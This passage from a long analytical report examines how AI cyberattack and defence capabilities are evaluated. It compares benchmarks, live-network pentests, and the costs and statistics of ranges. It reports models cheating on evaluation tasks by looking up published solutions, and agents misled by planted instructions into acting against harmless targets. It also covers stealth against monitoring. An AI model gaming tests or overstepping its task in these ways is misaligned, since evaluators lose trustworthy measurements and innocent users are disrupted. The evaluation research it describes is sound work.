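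The single tasks therefore understated the difference between the two models, which is the point about saturation in premise (2). They did not clearly understate what either model could do. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on simulated network attacks but never succeeded on Zero Energy, so its score would have led a reader to expect too much of it there. GPT-6 Astra's 100% matched its results on Zero Energy. In this comparison, the larger range showed that the single tasks had overstated the weaker model's ability, whereas premise (3) is that small environments understate ability.

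### Why the percentages don't share a scale

Irregular counts success in more than one way, which is one reason the GPT-6 Astra column doesn't show that the model is nearly perfect at puzzles, fairly good at campaigns and mediocre against real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of Irregular's 22 atomic challenges at least once (91%), and 9 of 10 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once (90%). Its average success rate on CyScenarioBench was 59%, but most of the gap between that and the 91% comes from the different counting method. When averages are compared, the model did better on the two kinds of atomic task involving attacks (100% each) than on the scenarios, but worse on evasion.

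The highest possible score also differs. Every atomic challenge has a solution by design, so a perfect attacker would score 100%. Nobody knows in advance whether a FrontierCyber challenge has a solution, since an up-to-date phone may contain no flaw that can be reached from the starting position. GPT-6 Astra scored 39% on the Hard challenges, which is 78% of the highest possible score if only half of them are solvable, but only 39% of it if all of them are.

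Even within FrontierCyber, a higher difficulty level does not reliably mean lower scores. Irregular assigns the four levels before any model attempts the challenges, using factors such as how closely experts have already examined the software, which protections it has and how many steps an attack would probably need. GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's scores rose slightly from Easy to Hard. Irregular acknowledges that individual predictions can be wrong, and recommends judging a model by its results across the whole suite.

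GPT-6 Astra's zero on the Elite level is also based on few challenges. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, the totals imply that Elite contains at most 32 of the 226, and it may contain far fewer. The zero shows that better models could still score higher on the suite, but gives little idea of how much higher.

FrontierCyber scores also become outdated as vendors fix some flaws and researchers publish others. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the suite and at the same time. It warns that runs in June and September aren't comparable even if the challenges haven't changed, since a flaw unknown in June may be public by September. The comparison between Astra and Sol used a single version, but a future model's score will be hard to compare with theirs unless Irregular runs Astra and Sol again.

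### Realism without size

FrontierCyber is much more realistic than a typical CTF, but many of its environments are not large. Some challenges involve just one image library, one database or one phone. They are realistic because the software is real and nobody has planted a flaw in it. Premise (4) treats making ranges larger and making them more realistic as a single remedy, but a test on one machine can be realistic too.

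Those single machines produced some of the strongest evidence that GPT-6 Astra can find weaknesses without direction. According to Irregular, the model discovered and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had not found, including one in a widely used database system and one in an up-to-date mobile phone. Not all of the 86 solved challenges involved such discoveries, because FrontierCyber also includes older software with known flaws that the model only has to work out how to exploit.

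Tests that use real software may also run without all of its protections. GPT-6 Astra took control of a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox for that challenge. Anthropic did the same for its much smaller Firefox test.

The harder suites separated the two models well, and real systems weren't necessary for this. Astra's average on CyScenarioBench, a simulation, was 2.2 times Sol's, and it solved 2.5 times as many challenges on FrontierCyber. Astra also scored far higher on OpenAI's newer ExploitBench set, which covers a single JavaScript engine. Difficulty seems to matter more than realism for telling strong models apart, though realism is more important for showing that a model can find a weakness the test's designers did not know about.

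A test can lose the ability to measure stealth as it becomes more realistic in other respects. The small atomic challenges showed that GPT-6 Astra was no better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection. Both of the challenges it never solved must have been evasion tasks, since it had perfect averages on the other two kinds. Zero Energy and FrontierCyber, two of the environments where it made its largest gains, would not have revealed this lack of improvement, because Zero Energy has no one to hide from and Irregular lists stealth tests among its future plans for FrontierCyber.

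Irregular worked with OpenAI on the assessment and benefits if AI companies come to see its newest suite as necessary. But it also published results showing that the suite's difficulty levels are uneven.

### Agents and professionals on a live network

Simulations can only approximate a working organisation, so the most direct check is to test an agent on a real network, with permission. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for vulnerabilities in a university network of about 8,000 machines, far larger than any of the ranges described above.

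The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its reports were correct. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 an hour for a professional tester. The test took place a year before Zero Energy and used much weaker models. It is good evidence that agents could already find real weaknesses in a large, untidy network that wasn't designed for them.

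Existing agents, including OpenAI's Codex, did worse than most of the professionals on the same network. As with Incalmo, a better scaffold greatly improved the result. A tester who had tried only the existing agents would have underestimated what AI could do there, so poor elicitation can still cause errors when the test uses a real network.

On the network, ARTEMIS also reported more false positives than the professionals did and had trouble with software that has a graphical interface. Small tests make agents look better than they are in both respects. In a CTF, a false positive usually carries no penalty because the model can submit another answer, and the model can normally do everything from a command line.

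The experiment still provides little evidence about defended networks. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed suspicious activity that they would otherwise have stopped. The participants were also looking for vulnerabilities, which is only part of an attack, and weren't trying to take over the university. Ten people on one network are a small sample, so ARTEMIS's rank is less certain than its discovery of nine real flaws.

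### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Realistic tests can also help settle a dispute about Mythos. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It concluded that the model was a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

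Small tests are good at measuring how well a model exploits known bugs. An evaluator can give two models the same bugs, as Anthropic did with the Firefox crashes, and count how many each turns into a working attack. It is harder to measure how well a model finds bugs, because nobody knows how many remain in a real program. If a new model finds a hundred bugs, an older one might have found most of them with the same budget and scaffold. A list of discoveries therefore doesn't show how much better the new model is unless someone also runs the old one.

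FrontierCyber compares two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same systems with the same goals. Astra found flaws that Sol had missed. This is better evidence of improvement at finding flaws than a count of one model's discoveries, but it doesn't isolate that skill, because a model normally has to exploit a flaw as well as find it to solve a challenge. Irregular also records partial progress, including cases where a model identifies a real flaw but can't exploit it. Publishing those counts for both models would show how much of Astra's lead came from finding flaws and how much from exploiting them.

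## What red teams and defenders need from a test

Premise (5) is that red teams and defenders need larger, more realistic ranges, but whether they do depends on what they are trying to decide. A test that helps with one decision can be nearly useless for another. An AI company may be deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, a security manager which defences to pay for first, and a buyer whether to let an AI tool act on a live network.

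### Deciding whether to release a model

Many of the red teams that inform release decisions work outside the company that built the model, and the company controls what they can see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three limits on these teams' work: how deeply they can inspect the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have.

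With black-box access, evaluators can only send prompts and read the replies. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token, and may let evaluators train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives evaluators full access to the model. Further training can bring out abilities that prompts alone don't, and token probabilities give steadier estimates than counting successes.

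Limited access tends to make evaluators miss dangers. If they can use only the public product, its safeguards hide part of what the model can do, and limits on the number of requests may leave them with too few runs for reliable statistics. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Cybench rose from 9.4% to 87.2% after OpenAI verified the researchers' account. All of Sol's earlier failures were refusals, so looser safeguards are the most likely explanation. But this wasn't a controlled experiment, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored lower after verification than before.

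Evaluators also often have little time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations. AISI and the testing organisation Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, evaluators can rarely build a scaffold suited to the new model or repeat tests that went wrong, so they may find only the obvious dangers.

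Haste and missing information can also cause false alarms. An evaluator who has no time to repeat a surprising success may report a fluke, and one who knows nothing about the training data may mistake a remembered solution for skill. Access to the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model, can also help an evaluator judge whether the model failed because of those instructions or because it lacked the ability.

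Charnock and colleagues base their argument on published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. They don't count the dangers evaluators have missed or the false alarms they have raised, so the size of the problem remains unclear.

A larger range makes a short deadline harder to meet. GPT-6 Astra's median solve on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. An evaluator with less than a week could run many such attempts in parallel, but would have time for only about three rounds, including any reruns after a fault. More time and a version of the model that doesn't refuse may help a red team more than a bigger network.

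For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts and identified seven kinds of security risk from outside access to AI models, including model theft and accidental leaks. They found that developers restrict access because of such risks, and that evaluators lack information they need. Google, itself a developer, supported the work. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the level of access to the stakes. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while white-box access might suit a model that is far more capable than its predecessors or whose release depends on the result.

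Small tests can still identify weak models. Models do worse on complete attacks than on single tasks, so a model that fails simple tasks despite good tools, a generous budget and no refusals is unlikely to take over a company's network by itself. If the model passes, evaluators need a large, hard range.

### Choosing which defences to strengthen

Knowing that a model solves 22% of hacking tasks doesn't help a security manager choose between phishing training, faster updates and better monitoring. Google DeepMind designed a framework for that choice, described in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). It follows an attack through its usual stages, from gathering information about the target to stealing data or causing damage, and assesses at which stages AI would lower the attacker's costs.

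"A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI" uses more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with data on past incidents, to pick seven common types of attack, such as phishing and malware. For each type, it uses incident records and experts' estimates to find the bottlenecks, meaning the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or expertise. It then chooses tests of the skills those stages require. The tests are meant to help estimate how much AI reduces the time, effort or expertise each stage takes.

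A simple sum shows why a single pass rate can't supply this. If stage i of an attack takes cᵢ hours of work and AI saves a share sᵢ of them, the share saved overall is

Σ sᵢcᵢ / Σ cᵢ

Suppose an attack takes 100 hours: 5 to gather information, 80 to write the exploit and 15 to stay hidden afterwards. Model A does all the information gathering, saving 5 hours, and Model B does half the exploit writing, saving 40. On a test with the same number of tasks from each stage, A might score 33% by passing all the information-gathering tasks, while B scored 17% by passing half the exploit-writing tasks. B would have half of A's score but save the attacker eight times as many hours.

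DeepMind tried the framework on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 50 unpublished CTFs from Pattern Labs (now called Irregular). The model solved 11, or 22%. Its success rate was 40% on staying undetected, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6.25% on exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI might already moderately help attackers keep their access to a network unnoticed, and that most evaluations paid too little attention to this.

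The differences between skills are less certain than they look. If each challenge tested one skill, the percentages correspond to solving 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16 challenges, and some skills may have had harder challenges than others. The limit of 30 commands per challenge may also have lowered the model's scores. The framework is about costs, but these results are success rates, so DeepMind had to infer from them where AI would save attackers money.

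Priorities based on such results can also go out of date quickly. In Irregular's later tests, GPT-6 Astra was far better at finding and exploiting flaws than at evading detection, the reverse of the order DeepMind found. The two sets of tasks may not be comparable, but a firm that invested in catching hidden intruders because of the 2025 results would now have reason to spend more on installing updates quickly.

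A varied set of small tasks suits this purpose better than a single large range. A model that gets stuck early in a range never reaches the later stages, where it might have been useful to an attacker who could get past the difficult part without its help.

### What attack tests leave out

An evaluator of a defensive tool has to check how it treats harmless activity as well as attacks. In the test by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, for example, AI defenders lost no points for making servers unreachable.

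The best model at attack isn't necessarily the best at defence either. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.5 led on Cybench with 94.1%, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 76.2%. On BOTS, an exercise in searching security logs, Opus 4.8 led with 93.9% of the points, while GPT-5.5 earned 81.0%. Each model could earn about half the points from memory, without looking at the logs, so both BOTS scores are probably too high. But GPT-5.5 did slightly better from memory, so memory is unlikely to explain its lower score. Models also only submit answers in BOTS, so they can't disrupt anything by acting on a wrong one.

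False alarms are hard to judge from a test in which attacks are common. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If a share π of all files is malicious, the share of its alarms that are correct is

0.95π / (0.95π + 0.01(1 − π))

If about 99% of a detector's alarms are correct on a test set where half the files are malicious, fewer than 1% of the same detector's alarms will be correct in an office where one file in 10,000 is malicious.

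*Assembling a Cyber Range to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning (AI/ML)* (Nichols, Spakes and colleagues, 2022) describes how Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American government research centre, compared AI-based security tools on costs and savings as well as accuracy. In the first of two competitions, each tool classified 100,000 files, half of them harmless. The researchers put the results into a cost model based on the work of the US Navy's security teams. The model covered the tool's price, the computing power and labour it used, the cost of responding to false alarms and missed attacks, and the savings from correct detections.

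Small sandboxes were enough for this competition. Each file had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that ran for less than five minutes before the system reset it. Running about 2,000 of these machines at once cut the testing time from a year per tool to about 16 hours.

The second competition, on spotting intruders in network traffic, needed a much larger setup. The researchers mixed attacks into real background traffic representing more than 1,000 users. Most of the tools needed several weeks to learn what was normal. About 400 extra machines exchanged mail and visited websites. Without this activity, a tool might have picked out the attacks just because the machines involved behaved differently from the rest.

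The rules of the file competition kept details of individual products secret, so the paper is more useful as a guide to testing than as evidence about the tools. The tools also predate AI agents that can investigate an alarm and respond to it.

An agent that acts on its alarms can do more harm than one that only reports them. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested how four models responded to incidents in a small simulator of logs, alerts and emails, some containing instructions planted to mislead the model. The models could isolate a machine, block a web domain or reset a user's account. When they acted, they always identified the real threat, but they often acted against harmless targets too. Each model played 40 episodes. In the table below, the last column is the third divided by the second.

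| Model | Episodes in which it acted | Episodes with a wrong action | Share of the episodes it acted in that had a wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |

Barnes considers Sonnet 4.5 better calibrated than GPT-5.2 because it gathered evidence for longer and made fewer mistakes. But judging by the last column, much of its advantage seems to have come from acting less often. In a real incident, holding back might have let the attacker continue, which the simulator's scoring doesn't penalise.

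Barnes also noticed during development that models were less willing to act when the simulated evidence lacked realistic details about its origin, so an unrealistic test could make a model look more restrained than it is. Barnes improved the evidence and kept the simulator small.

### From a simulator to a larger network

Developers often train defensive agents in simulators, because an agent that learns from its mistakes can't safely practise on a company's live network. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports the advice of a workshop of 25 specialists. The specialists warn that an agent may learn to rely on quirks of its simulator that don't exist in a real network. An agent that trains without simulated users may learn to stop attacks in ways that seriously disrupt normal work. They still recommend starting with a "minimum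 viable problem", which keeps the essential decisions but simplifies everything else, and then adding realism in stages.

An early paper, *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Li, 2023), reported that agents trained in a simulator transferred fully to an emulated network, which runs real software on virtual machines instead of only modelling its behaviour. But the training system had generated the simulator from that same network, so the result doesn't show that the agents could cope with a different one.

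*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding test. Agents trained in simulation, on varying network layouts, and then defended an emulated network of 37 machines for two hours at a time. Simulated employees sent emails and opened files while an automated attacker tried to spread. The agents could shut down a machine or cut it off from other parts of the network. They learned by reinforcement learning, improving through trial and error over many practice runs, and were not language models.

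Each defender's score was a running cost, made up of damage from the attack and disruption from the defender's own actions. These are the average costs with simulated employees present, so lower is better:

| Defender | Exploring attacker: total | Exploring attacker: disruption | Direct attacker: total | Direct attacker: disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,875 | 0 | 2,883 | 0 |
| Simple rule that reacts to alerts | 12,157 | 10,107 | 9,525 | 8,046 |
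| Agent trained on perfect alerts | 14,270 | 12,456 | 13,205 | 11,770 |
| Agent trained on imperfect alerts | 8,597 | 5,565 | 5,812 | 4,157 |
| Human operators | 2,875 | 1,069 | 2,956 | 815 |

Every defender reduced the damage from the attack. But against the direct attacker, which headed for one particular server, doing nothing scored better overall than any automated defence and about as well as the human operators. An evaluator who looked only at attack damage would have missed this and recommended any of the defenders. For the best agent to match doing nothing against this attacker, attack damage would have to be weighted about 3.4 times as heavily as it was.

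Adding simulated employees to the network raised the best agent's cost against the direct attacker from 3,214 to 5,812, mainly because the employees' normal work set off false alarms. A test without them would therefore have overstated how useful the agent was.

A small improvement to the simulator also produced a much better agent. The agent trained with a 1% rate of false alerts and a 1% rate of missed ones had costs 40% lower than the other agent's against the exploring attacker and 56% lower against the direct one. Its training was still easier than the task on the emulated network, where the rate of false alerts was about 3.3% with employees present.

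Against the exploring attacker, the best agent's advantage over no defence is uncertain, because its results varied widely between episodes and the experiment had only about eight episodes for each combination of agent, attacker and whether employees were present. Only five people served as human operators. But the harm from overreacting appears consistently across the automated defenders. Nyberg and colleagues say the approach is far from practical use.

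The researchers also misread results from the larger network. For several rounds, they credited the defenders with stopping the attacking software when it wasn't working properly. They discovered the fault only when they compared those results with the results for a defender that did nothing.

### Defenders testing their own systems

RAND's researchers point out that defenders can benefit from cheap attacking agents too. In the summer of 2025, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, used Claude Sonnet 4 to attack a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. The purpose was adversary emulation, which means reproducing a particular attack so defenders can see where it gets through. PNNL (2026) reports that defending against a complex attack of more than 100 steps took three hours with its system, ALOHA. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical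 infrastructure* gives the laboratory's estimate that reconstructing the attack would otherwise have taken several weeks.

The speed is useful because defenders can repeat the attack after each change to see whether it worked. PNNL's researchers had given Claude ready-made tools, so the result shows how much time a skilled team might save, not what Claude could do alone. The simulation was valuable because it reproduced the plant's computers and physical processes, and a larger network of office machines would have been a poor substitute.

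During a two-week exercise, a model found a serious misconfiguration in a copy of AISI's own cloud platform for under £150. According to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the models started with an ordinary researcher's access, and the whole project used less than £1,000 in model tokens. Neither figure includes the time of AISI's engineering and security staff, which probably cost far more.

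The staff compared three ways of using the models. Having them read the source code was the easiest to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of those flaws were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit. Experienced engineers had to sort through the reports, and this method took the most human time. The serious misconfiguration was found when the models could act on the running system, both as autonomous agents and with a security researcher approving each action.

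The exercise also tested AISI's monitoring, because the copy had the same monitoring as the live platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, while a more advanced one detected some of the aggressive behaviour. AISI would not have found its own misconfiguration or this gap in its monitoring by using a generic range, however large. For defenders, premise (5) is right about realism, but the environment needs to resemble their own systems more than it needs to be big.

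### Where a small sandbox is enough

A small environment can be enough to reject a defensive tool. A model that takes a wrong action in most episodes of Barnes's simulator isn't ready to control a company's network. A good score would be weaker evidence that a model is ready, because the simulator has no running services for the model to disrupt and its attacker follows a limited set of paths.

To check a known flaw or a patch, a defender usually needs only the affected program, configured as it is in normal use, and the input that triggers the flaw. If the attack works before the patch and fails afterwards, the patch has stopped that attack, and adding more machines to the test would add nothing to that finding. However, a different input might still trigger the same flaw. To learn whether the patch breaks other software, the defender would have to test it alongside the systems that depend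 on the program.

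## What realism costs in money and comparability

Realistic ranges are more expensive, and their scores are harder to compare. To compare two models, an evaluator has to give both the same problem under the same conditions, and repeat the test often enough to average out luck. This is difficult on real networks, because companies update their software and their staff respond differently to each intrusion. Evaluators sometimes give up a lot to keep scores comparable. AISI, for example, kept a token cap that it knew would hide some of the models' ability.

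### Building, running, timing and checking

Most of the cost of building a range is expert time. Experts usually script the networks, services and attacks by hand, which *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes as slow and costly. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, and six senior security experts worked on the open ranges of *AgentCyberRange*.

Automation can greatly reduce the work of building a range. The system built by Jiang and colleagues took about 16 minutes to set up each candidate range and run a first check. Of 1,840 candidates, 62.4% passed, so each usable range took about 26 minutes. In an audit of 150 accepted ranges, the original flaw still behaved as it should in 146. But the ranges are quick to build partly because they are alike. The 1,148 accepted ranges contain only 287 distinct attack chains and five basic network layouts. The system also keeps a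 range only if an AI agent can complete the attack using recorded instructions, which may exclude some of the hardest ranges.

Longer attacks are more expensive to run. A full run of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks cost about $3,000 in 2025 with extended reasoning switched off, or about $2 per task. On the AgentCyberRange networks, GPT-5.5 used an average of 37 million tokens and 85 minutes per attempt, so three attempts at each of the eight ranges took nearly 900 million tokens and 34 hours.

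AI defenders cost extra, though not always much. On a network of 30 machines, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues paid $63 to put an Opus 4.6 defender on every machine and $1.31 for a single defender that controlled them all. Both setups kept the attacker from capturing any flags. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), matches in which two AI teams attacked and defended cost about $8.45 each, counting both sides.

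Evaluators also pay for runs they can't use. On Hack The Box's lab of fifteen machines, 8 of 10 runs with Opus 4.5 ended early because connections dropped or tools froze, and the model captured at most one flag in each of those eight. Counting them as failures would have blamed the model for faults in the test.

Timing human experts can cost more than testing the models. An expert who has finished a range knows the route, so evaluators need a new person for each timing. Ten experts on a 20-hour range would cost about $12,000 at $60 an hour, the rate for a professional tester in the university experiment. Large sets of small tasks are no cheaper to time. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites research that experts need roughly five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. Timing one expert on each CyberGym task would take more than 7,500 hours and cost about $450,000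 at the same rate, 150 times as much as the model run. This helps explain why AISI relies on estimates of human time for most of its narrow tasks.

The last cost is checking that the environment works and that the successes are genuine. AISI's misconfigured router and the broken attacker in the study by Nyberg and colleagues show how easily a fault in a large environment can go unnoticed. Small tasks need checking too. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 tasks. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Excluding these reduced the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Strict warnings made cheating much less common, but eight models still passed at least one task by cheating. Evaluators therefore have to read the records of the runs, which are much longer for a long attack than for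 a puzzle.

### Why a few long scenarios give less information

Suppose an evaluator wants to know a model's average success rate on networks of a certain kind, and tests it on k of them with m attempts at each. Some networks suit the model better than others, and its luck varies between attempts at the same network. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the measured average, is

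SE = √(σ_b²/k + σ_w²/(k × m))

where σ_b measures how much the model's true success rate varies between networks, and σ_w how much its results vary between attempts at one network.

If the true success rate averages 50% across ranges and typically differs from that by 30 points on any one range, testing eight ranges with three attempts each gives a standard error of about 13 points, and a 95% interval of about plus or minus 26 points. Unlimited attempts at the same eight ranges would only reduce the standard error to about 11 points, because more attempts don't remove the error that comes from sampling only eight networks. With 1,507 separate tasks attempted once each, the standard error would be 1.3 points.

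Partial credit lets the ranges provide more information, but the gain is limited because progress on later machines depends on progress on earlier ones. The percentages in AgentCyberRange imply 41 scored targets, which give less information than 41 unrelated tasks would. CyberGym has a milder version of this problem, because ten projects supply about 38% of its tasks.

Adding single-program tasks can make a score more precise, but no number of them would show whether a model can find its way through a network.

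Active defenders add another source of variation, because the score then depends on the defender's skill as well as the attacker's. In the enterprise exercise run by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the same attacking model took 6 machines from one AI defender and 11 from another. Part of that difference may be due to the defenders' instructions rather than their ability, because the researchers developed the instructions with Opus 4.6 and did not adapt them for the smaller model.

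Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see an advantage in AI defenders, which should improve along with the attackers and so keep the range difficult. That would also make scores harder to compare over time. If next year's attacker does as well against next year's defender as this year's does against this year's, the score will stay the same even if both have improved a lot. An evaluator can keep using the old defender, but strong models will eventually beat it every time. Testing every attacker against several defenders would separate attacking skill from defending skill, but it requires more runs. With ten runs per pairing, testing five attackers against five defenders takes 250 runs, instead of the 50 needed if each attacker faces only one.

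### An open set of ranges

AgentCyberRange, which researchers at Fudan University released in June 2026, is designed to make realistic tests repeatable. One part has 15 real web applications, including WordPress, with 110 flaws in total. Fifty-six of the flaws were publicly known, and 18 were new ones that the researchers reported to the developers before using them. The researchers added the other 36 deep inside ordinary functions, so that an agent has to explore the application to reach them. The other part has 8 ranges with 156 internal machines, 113 of which are decoys that lead nowhere. Some ranges include antivirus software, fake targets that record intruders, or a simulated defender that reacts to noisy behaviour.

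The accompanying software runs each agent in its own container and resets the target between attempts. It checks results automatically by looking for effects on the target rather than relying on the agent's report. For a flaw that exposes a database, for example, it checks whether the agent's input retrieves a random string stored there. It then compares the web address the agent attacked with that of the known flaw, so the agent gets no credit for finding a different flaw of the same type. On the ranges, it looks for marker files that show which machines the agent controlled and whether it had full administrator rights.

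The table gives results for agents that started with only an address. "Any of three" counts a target if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Web flaws, average | Web flaws, any of three | Range targets, average | Range targets, any of three | Minutes per range attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% | 85 |
| Opus 4.7 | 14.6% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% | 92 |
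| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% | 90 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% | 81 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% | 111 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% | 104 |

Results varied widely between attempts. GPT-5.5 found 31 of the web flaws in at least one of its three attempts, but only 17 in more than one. Together with its average score, these figures imply that it found just five in all three. A single run would have given a poor idea of which flaws it could find.

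Most failures on the web applications came from too little exploration. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but 11% of those six away. On the ranges, agents wasted effort on machines with no usable weakness and overlooked passwords on machines they had already taken over.

The scores measure a model together with its scaffold, tools and limits. Each attempt had a two-hour limit, and GLM-5.1 averaged 111 minutes on the ranges, so many of its attempts probably ran out of time. A faster connection to the same model might have raised its score. The researchers excluded 12 range attempts in which Opus 4.7 refused to continue, so its average comes from fewer runs.

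AgentCyberRange also omits phishing, attacks on Windows domains (the central account systems of most large companies) and attacks on cloud accounts. The researchers warn that their automatic checks may miss partial progress or a valid route they hadn't anticipated. Agents found real flaws that weren't on the benchmark's list, including a new one in the image-generation program ComfyUI, and a person had to confirm each one. The benchmark is therefore easy to repeat for flaws its designers knew about, but it can't automatically score agents for finding others.

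### A large set of small tasks

CyberGym leaves out networks so that it can include more tasks. Its 1,507 tasks come from real flaws in 188 open-source projects. Google's automated testing service found all of these flaws, and the projects have since fixed them. The model receives the old source code and a short description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. A computer can check the answer without human judgement, because the input must crash the old version but not the fixed one.

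Wang and colleagues removed duplicate tasks and those with vague descriptions or flaws they couldn't reproduce. An AI model did some of this filtering, and people who checked 300 of the tasks agreed with the model 96% of the time.

CyberGym has enough tasks to show small differences between models and for researchers to study subsets separately. Wang and colleagues looked for signs that models had memorised the answers by comparing their results on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. They found no statistically significant difference for any of four models. But even CyberGym has few recent flaws. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the older flaws and 5.6% of the 142 newer ones. That gap could be due to chance, or to memorisation that the sample was too small to confirm.

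CyberGym still leaves out most of an attack. It covers memory errors in programs written mainly in C and C++, and the model doesn't have to take control of anything or avoid detection. The model also gets a description of the flaw, which saves it much of the searching. Without the description, GPT-4.1 triggered the intended flaw in only 3.5% of tasks. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) extends the approach to cover flaws from discovery to repair, so it tests a defensive skill, but it still doesn't include a network.

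Scale didn't prevent saturation either. GPT-5 had the best score in the original tests, 22.0% on a sample of 300 tasks. Less than a year later, Mythos Preview scored 83% on the full set. The security company depthfirst argues in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that the main version is now saturated and that some of the remaining failures come from the test setup. If so, a higher score would partly reflect how well a team had adapted to that setup.

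### Scoring the difficulty of a scenario

Two ranges are hard to compare if nobody knows how difficult each one is. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* presents an early version of a system for scoring difficulty. Before testing any model, the designers divide a scenario into steps and score each step on five capabilities: finding flaws, writing exploits, gathering information, staying hidden and deceiving people. They score a sixth, planning and coordination, once for the whole scenario. Written descriptions guide the scores, which usually run from 0 to 10. A challenge below 4 should be within reach of a newcomer to security research, while one at 9 or above requires a top expert.

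If the n capabilities in a step have scores c₁ to cₙ, the step's score is

step = ln(e^c₁ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1))

The hardest capability mostly determines a step's score. An exploit scored 3.0 with stealth at 1.9 gives a step score of about 3.2, and two capabilities at 3.0 give 3.7. The designers use the same formula to combine step scores into a scenario score, then add one fifth of the planning score.

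Irregular applied this to a ten-step exercise based on APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russian intelligence. The hardest step scored 3.4 and the whole scenario scored 5.4, which means the scenario calls for an experienced researcher even though a newcomer might manage each step. Planning accounted for 0.84 of that total.

The total also depends on how the designers count the steps. Ten steps of 3.0 combine to about 5.3 before planning is counted, and twenty combine to about 5.9. Irregular recommends building each step around one main capability, which leaves designers less choice in how to count. It also publishes the score of every step, because very different scenarios can have the same total.

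Irregular acknowledges that the scale is subjective and has colleagues review the scores before it uses a scenario. Expert judgement is much cheaper than timing people, but it measures how hard a scenario is for humans. GPT-6 Astra's uneven results on FrontierCyber showed that this can be a poor guide to how hard it is for models. A SOLVE+ score may therefore be more useful for judging how much expertise a successful model could give a novice than for predicting which scenario a model will solve.

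### Repeating runs where the result is uncertain

Evaluators usually repeat every task the same number of times, even after the result is clear. AISI's free tool optstop ends these repetitions early. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, explains that the tool recalculates a credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true success rate, as results come in. It does this for each task and for the whole group, and stops when

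W < δ

where W is the width of the interval, by default a 97% one, and δ is the precision the evaluator has chosen. It also stops if more runs have ceased to narrow the interval noticeably. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool multiplies W by five before making the comparison, so that it doesn't give up just before a rare success.

Pilditch tested optstop on mathematics, science and writing benchmarks, with about 200 questions repeated ten times and δ set at 5 percentage points. In nine settings it would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs and changed the scores by 0.6 percentage points on average. Savings were smaller for pass/fail scores than for continuous scores, because a pass or a failure carries little information. This is a reason to record how far a model gets through a range as well as whether it finishes.

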